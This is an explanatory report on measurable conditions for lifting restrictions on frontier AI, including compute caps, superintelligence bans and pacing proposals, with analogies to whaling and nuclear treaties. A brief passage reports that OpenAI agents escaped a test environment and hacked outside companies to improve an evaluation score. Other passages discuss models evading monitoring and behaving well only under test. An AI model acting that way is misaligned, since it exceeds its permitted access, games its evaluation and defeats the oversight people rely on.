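# Measurable conditions for lifting restrictions on frontier AI development

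## What is a lift condition, and what restrictions would need one?

A lift condition is a stated test that, once passed, relaxes or ends a restriction. The restrictions here are limits that states might place on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most people who propose such limits expect them to end one day, because a permanent limit would also give up whatever good the restricted systems could do, but they have written far less about when that should happen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, remarks that early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions, and that some people see the lack of a way to end them as an obstacle to any agreement.

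### The restrictions

A compute cap limits the computation used to train an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include limits on the scale of training in their draft agreement, and Finke takes a cap as the standard case. Developers under a cap can still make progress by finding better training data and more efficient algorithms, so the relevant measure is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If algorithms become three times as efficient after an agreement is signed, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP permits systems that would have needed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the time of signing.

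A ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work) would prohibit the feared result itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for such a ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and under control, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories.

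Other proposals would limit the use of AI for AI research, out of concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models in repeated rounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an international "speed limit" on self-improvement, though he ranks it among the harder things to negotiate, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model be barred from using it for frontier research, while everyone else may use it. Howard opposes slowing down and offered the rule as a challenge to Anthropic. A rival could use the top model to overtake, so he seems wrong that the rule would by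 definition hold the frontier still. But the restriction on a lab would lift automatically once another lab passed it.

A restriction needs a lift condition whenever the danger depends on something that may change while the restriction is in force. With frontier AI, the danger nearly always depends on the state of safety research. A cap on training compute eventually has to move, because FLOP are only a proxy for danger and a huge training run does no harm if the resulting system is safe. Finke suggests that a limit aimed directly at dangerous abilities, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need a lift condition, because it would catch only what is dangerous. That distinction is useful, but it probably exempts too many restrictions. The superintelligence statement names the ability itself and still carries a condition, because its signatories object to superintelligence that nobody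 can control but leave room for superintelligence that can be controlled.

States might accept limits like these for several reasons. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. The plan cites loss of control over AI, too little time for governments to make policy, concentration of power in a few countries and companies, and mass job loss. It would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The reason to act jointly is that a state that slows down alone falls behind those that do not.

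### The position in December 2026

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists. Three developments in 2026 have nonetheless made the exit a practical question.

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but left all three open. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, replied that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Marcus may be wrong about the motive, but his complaint is hard to answer until the terms are stated, because a promise to pause on unstated terms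 commits developers to little.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to the full text reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The statement had 1,224 signatures within about a day, including those of Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it.

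The signatories want mechanisms for pacing frontier AI development to exist, but they do not ask anyone to use them yet. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that they also left these mechanisms undefined. Their own comments differ so much that any actual lift condition would disappoint at least one of them. One OpenAI employee signed while vowing to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Another, Micah Carroll, thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

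*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace of development by mid-September. Governments have moved less. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." The two countries still held their first AI dialogue that month, and at a summit in Washington on 25 September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit produced no binding AI agreement, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).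 Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Some national restrictions on releasing models do exist. The Center for American Progress describes an unpublished US licensing system and says that the US government used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. Because the licensing system is secret, outsiders cannot check what test, if any, is used to decide when such a restriction ends.

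### The five parts of a condition

Suppose that a treaty contained the following clause. Both the wording and the numbers are invented.

> No party may train an AI system with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap rises to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP once the Inspectorate finds, in two consecutive yearly rounds of tests, that the strongest permitted models evade their monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. The Council of the parties confirms or rejects the finding by a two-thirds vote within 90 days. If the Council does not vote, the cap stays.

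The condition measures how often models evade monitoring. Choosing what to measure is the most consequential step, because developers who want the cap to rise will work on that rate and perhaps on little else. The threshold is 1 in 1,000 on two consecutive tests. If the threshold were "rarely" instead, the parties could argue for years over whether the same test results met it.

The Inspectorate takes the measurements. A real treaty would have to settle who appoints its staff and which models they may examine. Even after its finding, raising the cap requires a decision under an agreed rule, here a two-thirds vote, and that rule can matter more than the science. Among thirty states, two thirds means twenty votes, but if the United States and China are the only parties, both must agree, so each can veto any increase.

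The last part of a lift condition is the default, which determines what happens if nobody decides. Drafters can easily overlook it. Under the clause above, the cap stays in place if the Council doesn't vote, so a party that wants delay need only prevent a vote. If the final words were changed to "the cap rises", preventing a vote would instead help those who want the cap raised.

Real texts fall well short of this list. The superintelligence statement offers two quantities, scientific agreement and public support. Its only thresholds are the adjectives "broad" and "strong", and it names no measuring body, decision rule or default. These gaps are acceptable in an open letter, since its purpose is to gather signatures. Anthropic's formula is more complete in outline because it calls for an adjudicator, but it also doesn't specify what should happen if the adjudicator never rules.

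### Relaxation, termination and withdrawal

The example clause provides for relaxation, which raises the cap while keeping the treaty in force. Termination would end the restriction altogether. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation, since a high enough cap restricts nobody. In practice, a mistaken termination is harder to correct. Parties that regret raising the cap can refuse to raise it again, whereas after a termination they have to negotiate a new treaty, probably with rivals who have already started building.

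A right of withdrawal differs from either because it lets one state leave on its own judgement while the restriction continues for the rest, whereas a lift condition changes the restriction for everybody, based on a shared finding. The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles. The clause required "extraordinary events" that jeopardised the country's supreme interests, but it did not require anyone to show that the treaty had served its purpose. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty; they mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave.

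If a treaty limiting AI development has no provision for lifting the limits or withdrawing, it in effect sets a demanding lift condition, which is the consent of every party. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the parties may terminate a treaty at any time if all of them consent, so any one party can block a state that wants the limits lifted. The Convention also rules out withdrawal from a treaty that makes no provision for it, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

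### Finke's four desiderata

Finke proposes four properties by which to judge a condition.

- **Accuracy:** the condition captures whether the parties have adequately dealt with the risks. It should do so even when companies work to satisfy it without regard to its purpose, or when somebody spends resources on keeping the restriction alive after the danger has passed.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell without ambiguity when the condition holds, and the evidence is of a kind that all signatories trust.
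- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risks and benefits changes. Finke expects that a treaty without one would tempt states to cheat.
- **Precedent:** earlier agreements have used a similar condition with success.

The more accurately a lift condition tracks safety, the harder it generally is to verify. The parties want to know whether advanced AI has become safe to build, which depends on research progress and on how well societies can absorb the effects. Neither can be measured directly. The parties can check a date or a count without dispute, but these are only loosely linked to safety. Finke therefore rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy, and progress in preparedness (safety research plus social resilience) high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability.

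The invented clause has the same problem. Inspectors can count how often models evade monitoring in a test, but a low count may only mean that the models behave well in tests. A Google DeepMind employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." The drafters could instead write that the cap rises when the Inspectorate is satisfied that monitoring works in real use. That condition is closer to what they care about, but American and Chinese experts could more easily draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

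When these properties conflict, Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking rests on the assumption that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when states accepted inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable. Finke argues that states willing to negotiate such a treaty would probably share that fear. That may be true, but Bessent's remark in September suggests otherwise. If the fear is weaker, Finke's reasoning implies that the other three properties matter more, and the parties may well settle for a condition that is easy to check but only loosely related to the risk.

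### Why states that are behind care about the exit

Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt to frontier training would keep China in second place while it lasted. That disadvantage would be temporary if the halt had a credible end, but without one China would be giving up its chance of ever leading. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal on those terms. An opinion column in Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, reports an exchange in Beijing in which the American writer brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. His counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anecdote, but it fits a first principle for discussion that Chinese state television set out before the September talks,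 which was that the two sides must separate genuine security threats from what is "merely technological competition".

How much a limit preserves the leading state's advantage depends on its form. Under a uniform compute cap, the trailing state can keep adding compute until it reaches the cap, so the gap should narrow, although the leader keeps any advantage in algorithms. This helps little if the trailing state cannot get the chips, and BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A limit on AI-assisted research could block another way to catch up. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. That is easier for the leader to accept, because a slowdown that affects everyone equally also keeps the leader ahead.

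For China, the decision rule and the default may matter as much as the threshold. If China and the United States were the only parties to the invented clause, the United States could keep the cap in place by declining to vote, even after the Inspectorate had twice found the models safe enough.

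## When do existing proposals say the restrictions should end?

None of the main proposals for restricting frontier AI contains all five parts of a lift condition. They mostly describe the circumstances in which restrictions should end, without specifying who would decide that those circumstances had arrived or what would happen next.

The earliest prominent call for restrictions used a time period. In March 2023, as thezvi recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. The words "at least" left the end date open, and no leading lab complied.

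Four later proposals go further. The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a full draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan by ControlAI, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

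| Proposal | Quantity | Threshold | Measuring body | Decision rule | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Scientific agreement; public support | "Broad"; "strong" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| MIRI draft | Alignment record; consensus on methods; misuse and proliferation controls; a global project | "Years-long"; "established"; "strong" | Not stated for these items | The United States and China must both agree to end the ban | Ban stays |
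| *A Narrow Path* (summary) | Scientific foundations for controllable AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aguirre | Safety guarantees | "Provable", with no figure | International agency | The agency, after discussion with the signatories | Cap stays (implied) |

### Consensus and buy-in in the 2025 Statement

The signatories want the ban "not lifted before there is" such consensus and buy-in. Read literally, this sets the earliest point at which the ban could end but doesn't commit anyone to ending it then.

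Paraphrases already differ from the Statement's wording. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says the ban would last until the technology is reliably safe and controllable. That condition depends on the AI itself rather than on a consensus of scientists, who may judge it safe when it isn't or unsafe when it is. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) says the ban would last until the technology can be "deployed safely", which might let companies build it before then. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The Statement defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release requires only "most", so a ban based on the release would apply earlier.

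A treaty would also have to specify what the scientists must agree on. The Statement requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely and controllably. A researcher could believe that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a race would use it. Scientists would therefore have to judge institutions as well as algorithms, and computer scientists have no special authority on institutions.

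The Statement also doesn't define which scientists must agree, or how many, for there to be a "broad consensus". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Presumably the other 62% put the chance lower. If consensus required only six in ten AI researchers to put the risk below 10%, the field had arguably reached it two years before the Statement appeared, though few signatories would accept that threshold. Requiring nine in ten to put the risk below 1% might keep the ban in place for decades.

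Who votes matters as much as what share of them must agree. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the two most cited scientists in the world signed the Statement, so a panel of eminent figures might be more cautious than a group of conference attendees. Many of the researchers who know frontier systems best work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, but a panel without them would lose much of the relevant knowledge. Finke proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising remedies, but expects that for now their answers would be contradictory, with no clear majority.

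Public buy-in is easier to measure with polls, but the results are just as easy to misrepresent. Hardin reports a US survey in which 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone outside the 5%, which would count people with no opinion as opponents. Someone who wanted the ban lifted could likewise point out that 36% did not ask for a wait. A usable condition would fix the question, the countries and the required share before the results were known. A poll of Americans alone could hardly settle whether to lift a worldwide ban, and Finke notes that data from most countries are sparse.

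Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition, since a developer can work towards a safety standard. It fits the public condition less well, because people may reject superintelligence even if it is safe, for instance to keep their jobs.

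### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one way to implement the Statement's prohibition. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. They think the halt might have to last decades.

Their exit wording is tentative. The details "remain open to debate", and the conditions "may include" four things:

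- an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add progress on unemployment, concentration of power or geopolitical instability. Finke describes the global project as one of the draft's necessary conditions, which is firmer than "may include". The project is also an odd test of safety because, as Finke points out, it would reduce risk only indirectly, and its managers would still need to know when to go further. If the condition required a particular state to join, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

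These conditions appear in the explanatory report. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the fifteen articles contains no test for ending the restrictions, but it describes procedures that could include one. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides unanimously. A technical body tests new models and may update the FLOP thresholds unless a Council member vetoes the change. Fundamental changes need an amendment that the whole Council supports, and the parties review the agreement every three years. The technical body could therefore raise the cap if neither government objected, but ending the ban would require both to agree.

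An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, did set a default for medium-sized training runs. If the inspectorate did not answer a request within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, although the inspectorate could extend the deadline. The treaty had no end date. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but a government that changed its mind about the risks would gain little by doing so. Before leaving, it had to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other parties could still act against it if it then pursued superintelligence.

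Some critics object that MIRI's draft has no exit plan. They prefer to keep developing AI under tight control, as in AI 2040, the staged slowdown that Axios previewed. The draft's defenders answer that the governing body can judge safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) once developers produce credible ones. They think a more detailed plan today would be falsely precise, and that better-informed people should decide later.

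The critics reply that we can already say something about which kinds of safety case might work. They also worry that the research restrictions would slow the alignment work needed to end the ban, because that work benefits from capable models and plenty of compute as well as time. Defenders expect the governing body to grant extra compute when independent experts confirm that a safety project needs it. That would help, but progress towards ending the ban would then depend on case-by-case permission from the body that maintains it.

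The defenders are probably right that nobody can yet write a sound numerical test for aligned superintelligence. That excuses only the lack of a quantity to measure and a threshold. Even without knowing how alignment will be solved, the drafters could name the people who would examine a safety case, give them a deadline, and say what happens if they miss it.

### ControlAI and Aguirre

ControlAI divides its plan into three phases. The first aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, the second to build international institutions that keep the prohibition stable, and the third to develop the science for "transformative AI under human control". The 20 years are a target for how long the measures should hold, not an expiry date. ControlAI's summary gives no test for moving from prohibition to development. The third phase includes a "metrology of intelligence", a science of measuring intelligence,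 which suggests that the instruments for such a test do not exist yet.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty by Miotti (ControlAI's founder) and Wasil, refers in its preamble to the international community being "confident that such technologies can be controlled". It also calls for the necessary governance measures to be in place. Governments can at least declare such confidence, but they can do so for any reason.

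Aguirre would allow a cap on AI training to be raised, although Finke cites Aguirre for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI, which would mean no lift condition. Aguirre's plan limits training to 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of running AI systems to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. An international agency could lower the training cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if that seemed safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". Aguirre explains elsewhere that a guarantee should include the probability of a failure and a reason to believe the figure. Of the four, this proposal comes closest to a measurable test, but it doesn't set a maximum probability of failure.

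In practice, the condition for superintelligence may never be met. Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, and sees only a slim hope that some entirely different design could have provable safety properties. Going beyond the gates would also require a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole, but Aguirre gives no procedure for making it.

Aguirre includes one exit condition unrelated to safety. The United States would pause first and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to follow. This condition is fairly easy to check and protects the country that pauses first, but it would free American developers from the restrictions when the race was most dangerous.

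### Finke's grades for seven types of condition

Finke sorts possible conditions into seven types and grades each against the four desiderata.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
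| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

The Statement's condition of scientific consensus and most of the conditions on MIRI's list belong under preparedness. Finke himself recommends giving a new organisation five years to propose the conditions, which combines a time limit with leaving the conditions to be specified later.

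Some of the grades look doubtful. For an agreement with no condition, the table rates precedent as medium but Finke's discussion rates it as low. Low seems right, because all eight regimes in the treaty survey give states some way out.

Finke grades the absence of incidents as high for verifiability, but concedes that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, and parties to a treaty could argue over many of those. A medium grade would be easier to defend. Even a medium grade for accuracy is generous, because a cap prevents people from building the systems whose danger is in question. A decade without incidents from weaker models would reveal little about stronger ones. A party that wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident.

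The high accuracy of preparedness also calls for caution, because it describes the category rather than any specific condition that someone has written. Finke sketches several candidates but recommends none. One would require a capable model to produce no harmful output when paid testers attack it. In the experiment behind this idea, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the closed round might therefore have raised the cap for a system that outsiders could defeat within a week.

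### Why earlier treaties offer no model

The eight regimes that Finke surveyed have no test of success, only time limits and ways to leave. START, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, had a 15-year term with an option to extend, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it for everyone after a minimum period by giving two years' notice, which Japan did.

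Other treaties have no time limit but allow states to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention requires a withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events and give three months' notice. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a withdrawing state that is in an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. States must wait three years before they can give notice under the Paris Agreement on climate change, and four years under the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

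The lack of lift conditions in Finke's eight treaties is weaker evidence against such conditions than it may appear, because none of the treaties tried one and failed. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention never expected germ warfare to become acceptable, so they had no reason to write a test for allowing it. Most signatories of an AI agreement would hope to build the restricted systems eventually, so they would have a reason to write one, though none of the eight treaties offers a test to copy.

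## Which past restrictions had lifting conditions that were never met?

Some other treaties and laws do contain the kind of test that Finke's eight lack, and several of those tests have gone unmet for decades. The examples here come from whaling, nuclear power, mining and nuclear testing. The nuclear test ban is relevant even though its condition governs when the restriction starts, because that condition requires action by every listed state, much as MIRI's draft would require both the United States and China to agree before its ban could end.

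### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains that these states had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats negotiated the treaty. The list therefore included the countries best placed to build a bomb.

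So far 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified the treaty, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In July Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), an announcement by the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO), but this brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

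A rule like this is hard to satisfy even when most states are willing. If each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying within thirty years, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10%. In reality the decisions are linked, which has made the rule harder to satisfy. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That left nine of the 44 states missing after 27 years, up from eight.

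In 1996 India objected to the entry-into-force provision, telling the other negotiators that it was unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. India also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament. The final text still required India's ratification for the treaty to take effect. If ratification stalls, the treaty provides only for periodic conferences on how to speed it up. States held the fourteenth in 2025, but these conferences can't remove a state from the list of those that must ratify.

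Work on the monitoring network went ahead anyway. A preparatory commission has spent almost thirty years building stations that detect waves from explosions in the ground, oceans and air, or sample the air for radioactive traces. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations and installed eight more, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One of the stations certified that year is in China, which has not ratified the treaty. Much of a verification system can evidently be built before the political condition is met, although on-site inspections must wait until the treaty is in force.

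The treaty's defenders say it works without being in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, credits it with helping to create a powerful global norm against testing, and North Korea is the only state known to have set off a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But the norm now looks weaker. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. On-site inspections might help to settle such an accusation. Even if the treaty were in force, a party could still withdraw on six months' notice by citing "extraordinary events" (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026).

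### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's rules, reproduced in its *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946* (2018), still contain the clause that set this limit. The clause commits the Commission, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the zero limits.

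The deadline required the Commission only to assess and consider the matter, and the limits would stay at zero if it then did nothing. The clause gave no population size at which hunting could resume. The paragraphs just before it did contain numerical tests, which banned hunting of any stock more than 10% below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch and allowed limited hunting above that line. The moratorium overrode these tests because they had worked badly, partly for lack of reliable data.

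The Commission's scientists then spent over eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, which sets safe catch limits for plentiful stocks despite gaps in the data. The *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted that the procedure completed "the main scientific component" of a system for managing whaling, but barred anyone from using it until the members had agreed on the rest of the system, including inspectors, observers and a way to keep total catches within the limits.

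The Commission had good reason to want inspectors, because it had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. Even a scientifically sound limit does not protect whales if crews can lie about what they kill. But no text defined adequate supervision. According to the Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002), members were still debating in 2001 how many international observers to require, how to track ships, how often crews should report, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, how to trace whale products on the market and who should pay.

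The negotiations also expanded to new subjects in 2004, when the Commission's chair proposed a package that added animal welfare provisions and would have confined whaling to national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years. Some governments found the proposals on welfare and on checking catches inadequate. Some also objected to any link between completing the package and lifting the moratorium, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. Even perfect supervision would not have been enough for those governments to agree to lift it.

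In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It lost by 23 votes to 29, and needed three quarters of the votes cast to pass. The Animal Welfare Institute, which was on the anti-whaling side, reports in *2005* (2005) that the pro-whaling countries at that meeting accused their opponents of deliberate stalling. A year later the working group reported an impasse and recommended no further collective work. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that the members also voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", but a bare majority could not end it.

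The three-quarters rule favours whatever is already in place. Opponents of whaling overcame the rule in 1982 with 78% of the votes, and it has protected the moratorium since then. The Commission now has 89 members, so if all of them voted, lifting the moratorium would take 67 votes and keeping it would take only 23.

Countries that wanted to hunt found other ways around the moratorium. It doesn't bind Norway or Russia, because both objected in time and never withdrew their objections. Iceland left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that amounted to its own lifting condition. It would not allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the supervision scheme were progressing. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation. The talks stalled in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that autumn. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and now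 hunts commercially in its own waters. The long stalemate therefore weakened the Commission's influence over some of the countries it most needed to supervise.

The moratorium on commercial whaling is still in place. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution at the Commission's Hobart meeting in autumn 2026 that would have created a way to resume commercial whaling, but that it was no longer under consideration by the last day. Observers praised the Commission for keeping the ban.

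Defenders can argue that the moratorium should have continued after its first rationale no longer applied, because scientific uncertainty was never the only motive. The Commission's history lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the factors behind the 1982 vote, and a government that thinks it wrong to kill whales for profit has no reason to change its mind when the population recovers. Threats such as climate change have also grown. The Commission raised that concern in 1994, when it said that environmental research might affect the management scheme, even though its scientists saw little advantage in adjusting their formula.

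Critics think that this breaks the original bargain. Morishita (2013), of a Japanese fisheries institute, writes in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* that the moratorium is contradictory and that whales are not endangered. The second claim is too broad, since the North Atlantic right whale, for example, is close to extinction. But the scientists' procedure would allow catches only from plentiful stocks, so the rarity of some species is a weak reason for never using it.

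Defenders of the whaling ban may well be right, but they never had to win a vote for a permanent ban on ethical grounds because the temporary one stayed in place by default. The purpose of a ban on superintelligence could change in the same way. Governments might adopt it because nobody can control such systems, then keep it to protect jobs. That could be a reasonable policy, but a state that had signed for safety reasons would have grounds to feel cheated.

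### California's ban on new nuclear plants

California's 1976 law on nuclear power has all five parts of a lift condition, which makes its record more discouraging. Under the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*, the state may not permit a new nuclear plant until its Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated technology exists for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it.

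The rest of the procedure is unusually careful about delay:

1. The Energy Commission reports its finding, with reasons, to the state legislature.
2. Either house has 100 legislative days to reject the finding by majority vote. It must give reasons and, as far as possible, explain what would satisfy it.
3. After a rejection, the Energy Commission re-examines the question. If it reaches the same conclusion, only a statute passed by both houses within another 100 legislative days can overrule it.
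4. If the legislature does nothing at either stage, the Energy Commission may start to license plants.

Once there is a positive finding, inaction favours lifting the ban. The law doesn't require a working disposal site. Yet after fifty years the legislature has had no positive finding to consider. The condition depends on the federal government, which has no obligation to California to decide. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national repository, but the Obama administration abandoned the project.

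Even with federal help, the requirement that disposal be "demonstrated" would be hard to meet. The law doesn't specify how much waste a project must bury or how long the waste must stay contained. High-level waste remains dangerous for many thousands of years, so any demonstration covers a tiny part of the relevant period. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, and the Energy Commission might accept that as a demonstration, but an American agency would still have to give its approval.

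The condition has also come to be understood as stricter than it is. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) describes the law as a ban that lasts until the federal government finds a permanent storage place. The statute requires only an approved technology, which could exist years before anyone agreed where to use it. Legislators who believe the stricter version may wait longer than the law requires.

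The ban was still in force in September 2026, when Penn reported that the legislature had passed a bill the month before to commission a study on partly lifting it. The bill had more to do with California's goal of getting all its electricity from clean sources by 2045 than with waste, and Penn finds lawmakers much less worried about spent fuel than they used to be. Others, including the Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), call for full repeal. If the ban ends soon, it will probably be because priorities changed, with the condition still unmet.

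The law can reasonably be defended as having worked as intended. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld it, accepting that California could refuse new plants on economic grounds while the cost of dealing with their waste was unknown. Spent fuel still sits at the plants that produced it. On this view, fifty years have passed without a finding because the waste problem is unsolved, not because the law was badly drafted. This argument is less persuasive as a defence of the word "demonstrated", whose vagueness would matter as soon as somebody claimed to have a solution.

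### Wisconsin's mining law and the seabed review

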